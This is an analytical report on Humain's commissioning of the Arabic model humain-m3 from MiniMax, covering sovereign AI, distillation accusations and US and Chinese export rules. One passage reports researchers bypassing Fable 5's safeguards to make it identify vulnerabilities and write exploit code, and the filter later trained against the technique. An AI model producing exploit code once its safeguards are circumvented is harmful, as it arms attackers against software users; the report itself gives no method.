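Neither company has published the price of the commission, so it is difficult to judge how much cost mattered. Humain was willing to spend $3 billion on xAI and agreed a deal worth hundreds of millions of euros with Mistral, so it was not looking for savings everywhere. M3's weights were free to download. If Humain had mainly wanted a low price, it could have done the Arabic training itself, though commercial use might have required MiniMax's permission. A commission makes more sense if Humain also wanted help from MiniMax's engineers, who knew the model.

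### Did Humain want a model that nobody could switch off?

Once Humain has the weights on its own computers, no foreign company can withdraw them remotely. CNAS (2026) reports that countries increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single AI supplier. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that mistrust of American data rules and infrastructure is pushing medium-sized powers towards open-source models.

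硅星人Pro applies this argument to humain-m3, using the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as its example. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

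Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

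The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a letter that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The interruption was short, but it worried foreign governments. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main international reaction as concern that the United States held a "kill switch" over AI models. For example, a hospital that had built its appointment system on Fable 5 would have had to switch models within hours because of a decision in Washington.

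Humain does not appear to have cited the suspension publicly, and the announcement of humain-m3 doesn't mention it. Knowing when Humain hired MiniMax would help show whether the suspension played a part. It can't have been the original reason if Humain hired MiniMax before 12 June, and it could have influenced a decision made in July, though the date alone wouldn't prove that.

The wish for control also doesn't explain why Humain chose a Chinese company, because Mistral promotes open weights for the same purpose. Humain still relies on American technology, too. Its data centres use chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and some have Cisco networks, as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports. In October 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, guaranteed American officials that the company would not buy equipment from China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg's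 *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain evidently treats Chinese models and Chinese hardware differently.

### Are models interchangeable?

Humain may also have seen choosing a Chinese model as a small commitment, because it plans to let Node's customers switch easily between models. A bank, for example, could use humain-m3 for Arabic letters and an American model for programming, then replace either when a better one came out.

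This explains why Humain was comfortable working with five developers at once. Switching is easier for Node's customers, however, who may only have to change a setting and repeat some tests, while Humain would have to repeat the Arabic training on a new base. From the supplier's side, 硅星人Pro argues that a customer can switch to another base but is more likely to stay because of the cost of new training and testing. The trillion tokens of Arabic text would be the easiest part for Humain to move, if it owns them.

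### How unusual is the deal?

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI systems it can host, control and adapt itself. By mid-2026, CNAS had counted 184 such projects in 67 countries, including 41 launched in the first half of the year. It counts only projects with government backing, a link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in computing, models or data. Most build infrastructure such as data centres, and about a third develop or adapt models.

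Building on a foreign model is common. According to CNAS, 25 of roughly 63 model projects disclose which existing models they use. Most of those 25 adapt foreign open-weight models, and 14 use Llama. About 40% of all the projects train from scratch, the highest share so far.

硅星人Pro says, citing CNAS, that the number of projects built on open weights more than doubled after the end of 2024. This is probably a misreading of a figure about models trained from scratch. CNAS reports the growth, to 21 projects, directly after a sentence about such models, and elsewhere it finds that the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year.

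Chinese base models were still uncommon when Humain made its announcement, and CNAS had found them in only six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates used Alibaba's Qwen, while Kazakhstan had help from China's 01.AI. If CNAS adds humain-m3, Saudi Arabia will be the seventh country and MiniMax the third Chinese supplier.

Close ties with Washington haven't prevented such choices. The UAE released K2-Think, a model based on Qwen, a few months after announcing Stargate UAE, its large data centre project with American companies. Chavez estimated that about a quarter of new national models could be based on Chinese ones by the end of 2027 if Qwen kept gaining one project every three months. The projection rests on only five projects, and Chavez noted that Alibaba might release fewer open models in future.

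There is also a practical case for local models. 硅星人Pro cites K-BrowseComp, a Korean test of 400 tasks that require searching local websites and checking evidence. Leading models scored between 30% and 45.67% on the human-verified tasks. An assistant in Riyadh could have the same trouble finding the right form on a ministry's website. The test shows that strong general models can struggle with local information, but it doesn't show that more training on local text would solve the problem.

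### What did MiniMax gain?

MiniMax gained a state-owned customer that it can cite when it approaches other governments. 硅星人Pro expects such customers to pay for model adaptation, local installation and long-term support, in addition to the usual fees per token. The deal also fits MiniMax's expansion abroad. In July, MiniMax agreed an exclusive partnership with the cloud company Nebius. It has also worked with the American chip company SambaNova, which added M3 to its cloud service in August.

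The financial benefit is harder to see. MiniMax's shares rose 11.3% on the morning of 4 September but closed up only 1.8%, at HK$361.40, according to Dou. That was less than 5% above their first-day close in January. Shares also move for other reasons, so even the 1.8% rise may have had little to do with Humain.

### Has Humain exchanged one foreign supplier for another?

CNAS finds that most countries understand control over a model as the ability to run, change and govern it at home, even if someone else created it. This partly answers the objection that a Saudi model built by a company in Shanghai is hardly independent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for such mixed systems and argues that countries have always built AI this way.

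By that standard, Humain needs the weights, enough computers and people who can retrain the model. It presumably has the first two, since it already offers humain-m3 on its own platform. Whether it has the third depends on how much of the Arabic training its own team did, which is still in dispute. The question already matters because MiniMax released a faster successor to M3 less than seven weeks after Humain's announcement. If Humain's engineers can produce the next Arabic version themselves, the company depends on MiniMax only for the base model. Otherwise it will have to commission MiniMax again or hire another developer.

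MiniMax could also stop publishing its best models. Humain would still have humain-m3, but it would have to find or train a new base model as humain-m3 gradually fell behind.

### Did MiniMax train on American models' answers?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and said they targeted programming and tool use, which are also M3's main strengths.

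Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and outsiders can't check the account records behind the accusation. It is unclear whether MiniMax has publicly responded to the accusation, which came more than three months before M3's launch and so doesn't establish what MiniMax used to train M3.

Training on another model's answers is common. Arabic-DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Anthropic's complaint is more serious because it involves fake accounts and large-scale copying of a competitor's abilities without permission. If the accusation is true and MiniMax used the material for M3, humain-m3 probably inherited some of those abilities, since the Arabic training started from M3's parameters.

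The dispute could be awkward for Humain, which works with Microsoft and, according to Hancock, hopes to list its shares in New York as well as Saudi Arabia by 2029. American investors may well ask where its models came from. Humain could prepare by getting a written account of M3's training data from MiniMax and publishing as much of it as the contract allows.

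## Do American and Chinese export rules allow such a deal?

American and Chinese export rules probably allow such a deal. No export rule in force in September 2026 clearly stopped a Chinese company from building an Arabic model for Humain. The main doubt concerns the American rules, because Humain buys advanced US chips under unpublished conditions and neither company has disclosed where the Arabic training took place.

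The law treats four acts differently, and the deal did not necessarily involve all of them:

| Act | Whose rules | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells advanced US chips to Humain | American | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Humain runs a Chinese model on those chips | American | No known restriction | No known restriction |
| A Chinese company trains a model on US chips in a third country | American | Mostly unrestricted | Licence needed above a size limit |
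| A Chinese company delivers a model to a foreign customer | Chinese | Large models not yet on the control list | Draft controls, with registration for listed technologies |

### Humain's licence for American chips

In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department announced that Humain and the Emirati company G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the approval to 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. The chips were worth about $1 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6% of that number.

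The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, was discussing the requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. The institute, a Washington think tank, supports such exports because it believes the United States needs computing capacity in partner countries to stay ahead of China.

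The unpublished conditions matter for humain-m3 because they could be stricter than the general rules. They might, for example, bar Humain from letting Chinese engineers use its chips. A month before the approval, Tareq Amin gave American officials an assurance about Huawei equipment, but it is unclear whether Humain also promised anything about Chinese models or their developers.

In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia plans by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It is unclear whether the chips for this expansion count towards the original 35,000.

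G42 now has easier access to chips than Humain. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its trade and investment ties. The UAE's Qwen-based K2-Think evidently didn't disqualify the country, although K2-Think was adapted from public weights and, as far as is known, wasn't commissioned from a Chinese company.

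### Running a Chinese model on American chips

US chip controls mainly depend on who receives the chips or computing power, and for what purpose. A Saudi company that downloads MiniMax M3 and runs it on its own licensed Nvidia chips is still a Saudi user. No known US export rule forbids this, though Humain's own licence might.

The United States briefly had an export classification for AI model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. The government formally removed most of that rule, including the classification for weights, in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government can still act against a particular model, as it did when it suspended foreign access to Fable 5, but that order concerned an American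 company's service.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Export controls therefore did not bar data centres from giving these companies remote access to chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

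The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for all AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to or for certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so MiniMax could not avoid the rule by opening an office in Riyadh.

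The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and covers training and running advanced models. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. BIS will consider each licence application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

Humain cannot avoid the rule by buying chips for itself and later renting them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster explains that such a change of use also needs a licence, even if the holder of the chips was not involved in the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

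The same rule introduces a licence requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Saudi Arabia has long belonged to a different group, D:4, for which the rule restores an earlier licence requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that the government's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which older requirements still applied.

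### How much computing power is "significant"?

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s before it needs a licence. The limit allows far fewer of the newer chips, which are fastest with 4-bit numbers. A GB300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, so about 200 of them reach the limit, or 0.6% of the 35,000 that Humain may buy.

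The Arabic training could fit under this limit. By the earlier estimates, it needed between 92,000 and 480,000 H100 chip-hours, so 758 H100s would finish it in 5 to 26 days. A cluster like Qatar's, with 256 H100s, has a total TPP of about 4 million. Training a large model from scratch could exceed the limit. South Korea's A.X K1 used 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, which have the same TPP per chip as H100s, for a total of 16 to 24 million.

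The rule can thus restrict a Chinese company that trains a new base model abroad but leave it free to adapt an existing one. However, the limit applies to the whole data centre, not to each project. If Humain already provided 600 H100s to another Chinese company in one of its data centres, MiniMax could use only 158 more there without a licence. Humain may also have to count several sites together, because the rule treats data centres as one if they share resources and balance work over a network.

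Ordinary use of humain-m3 is very unlikely to reach the limit. Even if a Chinese construction company in Riyadh used an entire eight-chip H200 server continuously, that would be only about 1% of the permitted amount.

### Where the training took place

MiniMax finished at least the main Arabic training before Humain's announcement on 3 September, if MiniMax did it at all. The remote-access rule came 11 weeks later, so it matters more for the next version than for humain-m3 itself. The possible cases are:

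| Who trains, and where | humain-m3, before the rule | A new version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's staff, on Humain's chips | Allowed, unless Humain's licence forbids it | Same |
| MiniMax, on Humain's chips | Generally allowed, but Humain's licence could forbid it | Same, with a further licence needed above the limit |
| MiniMax, on US chips rented in another country | Generally allowed | Licence needed above the limit |
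| MiniMax, on chips in China | Depends on how MiniMax got the chips | Same |

A mixed team, with Humain's staff running the training in Riyadh and MiniMax's engineers logging in to correct problems, would be harder to classify. Humain could argue that the computing power was for its own model. But the rule covers direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. MiniMax would be using the chips to fulfil its contract, so BIS could reasonably see it as a user. If the next version would exceed the limit, Humain would be wise to ask BIS before arranging the work this way.

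Past remote training may also carry some legal risk. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies. One could argue that some of the chips were meant for those companies from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance from 31 May 2026 that exporters already needed a licence for advanced chips intended for companies headquartered in China. A data centre that bought chips specifically for MiniMax would be more exposed to this argument than one that rented out spare capacity for a month.

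Training in China would not necessarily have broken US rules. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. BIS has since approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that American companies asked to ship to Chinese groups over six months, according to government records reported in Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The Pentagon believed that some of the buyers had links to China's army. MiniMax is not among the groups named in the article, but the approvals show that a Chinese developer could have lawful access to American chips in China. It could also have used Chinese chips.

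### Would Congress's objections reach Humain?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees issued a report criticising American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these models because they are good, cheap and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

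These recommendations are not law, and as The Record describes them, they cover where Americans use Chinese models. They would not stop a Saudi company with US chips from running humain-m3 for a bank in Jeddah. But Humain could lose customers if Congress adopted them. For example, a translation company working for the US State Department might have to avoid humain-m3 if lawmakers counted a Saudi-owned model built on M3 as Chinese.

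In the remote-access rule, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or sanctions against companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Nothing suggests that humain-m3 involved evasion. But Saudi Arabia has far more to lose from a dispute over chips than it could gain from one language model, so it has a strong reason to keep Chinese training jobs small or get a licence.

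### China's draft controls

China also wants more control over AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list yet. In the meantime, companies must register before they export a listed technology, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

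Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published details of the draft on 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists three numerical tests for large models from that post. humain-m3 comes out like this:

| Test in the draft | humain-m3 |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Probably well below |
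| More than 2 trillion parameters | 428 billion |
| Capability in the global top ten | Unlikely, but it depends on the ranking |

M3's token count is undisclosed, but even at 100 trillion, the scale mentioned earlier, the rule of thumb for training gives:

6 × 23 billion × 100 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 14% of the threshold, and the extra trillion Arabic tokens add only 1%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit. The capability test is vaguer, since a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases a new model.

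The draft would ban exports of models of any size trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses these categories for data that could affect national security, among other things. The Arabic text probably contains little such data, but M3's original training data is undisclosed. The draft would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. This ban should not apply to humain-m3, which is a general model, but it might apply to a special version for a Saudi ministry.

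### Are unreleased weights "already public"?

China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). MiniMax M3 should qualify, since its weights and the paper on its attention method are already online.

humain-m3 is a harder case because its weights do not appear to be public. On a strict reading, the exemption covers M3 but not a customised set of weights that only Humain and perhaps MiniMax have. MiniMax could argue for a broader reading, in which the technology consists of M3's design and the well-known method of continued pretraining, both of which are public. The strict reading seems more natural, since the weights are what a customer pays for and nobody can reproduce them from a paper.

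The exemption would matter only if another part of the draft covered humain-m3, and none appears to, given the model's size and computation. MiniMax also reportedly delivered the model before the ministries published the draft. The draft could cover a later version that was much larger or ranked among the world's best. In that case, publishing the weights would help, because AsiaOne reports a simplified licensing procedure for open-source exports. MiniMax could also keep the model on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which the draft doesn't restrict, but it could then cut off Humain's access.

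If Humain's engineers did the Arabic training in Saudi Arabia from M3's public weights, MiniMax may have exported nothing new except advice.

### MiniMax's reported clearance

Yuyuan Tantian also reported that MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". It did not say which models or contracts the registration covered, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash the next day, which is consistent with the report.

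If the report is correct, the draft is not a good explanation for the late release of humain-m3's weights, because MiniMax had its clearance by 22 October, six days after the ministries proposed the controls. Unfinished safety training remains a more likely reason.

### Have officials objected?

It is unclear whether any American or Chinese official has objected to humain-m3 itself. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but it was responding to the US rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The article 王 wrote for MiniMax's home district in Shanghai seemed to welcome the deal.

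The US Commerce Department decides on Humain's chip licences, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, is a critic of reliance on foreign AI. Humain still wants many more chips than the 35,000 in its first approval, so an official who disliked the MiniMax deal could put pressure on the company without a new law.
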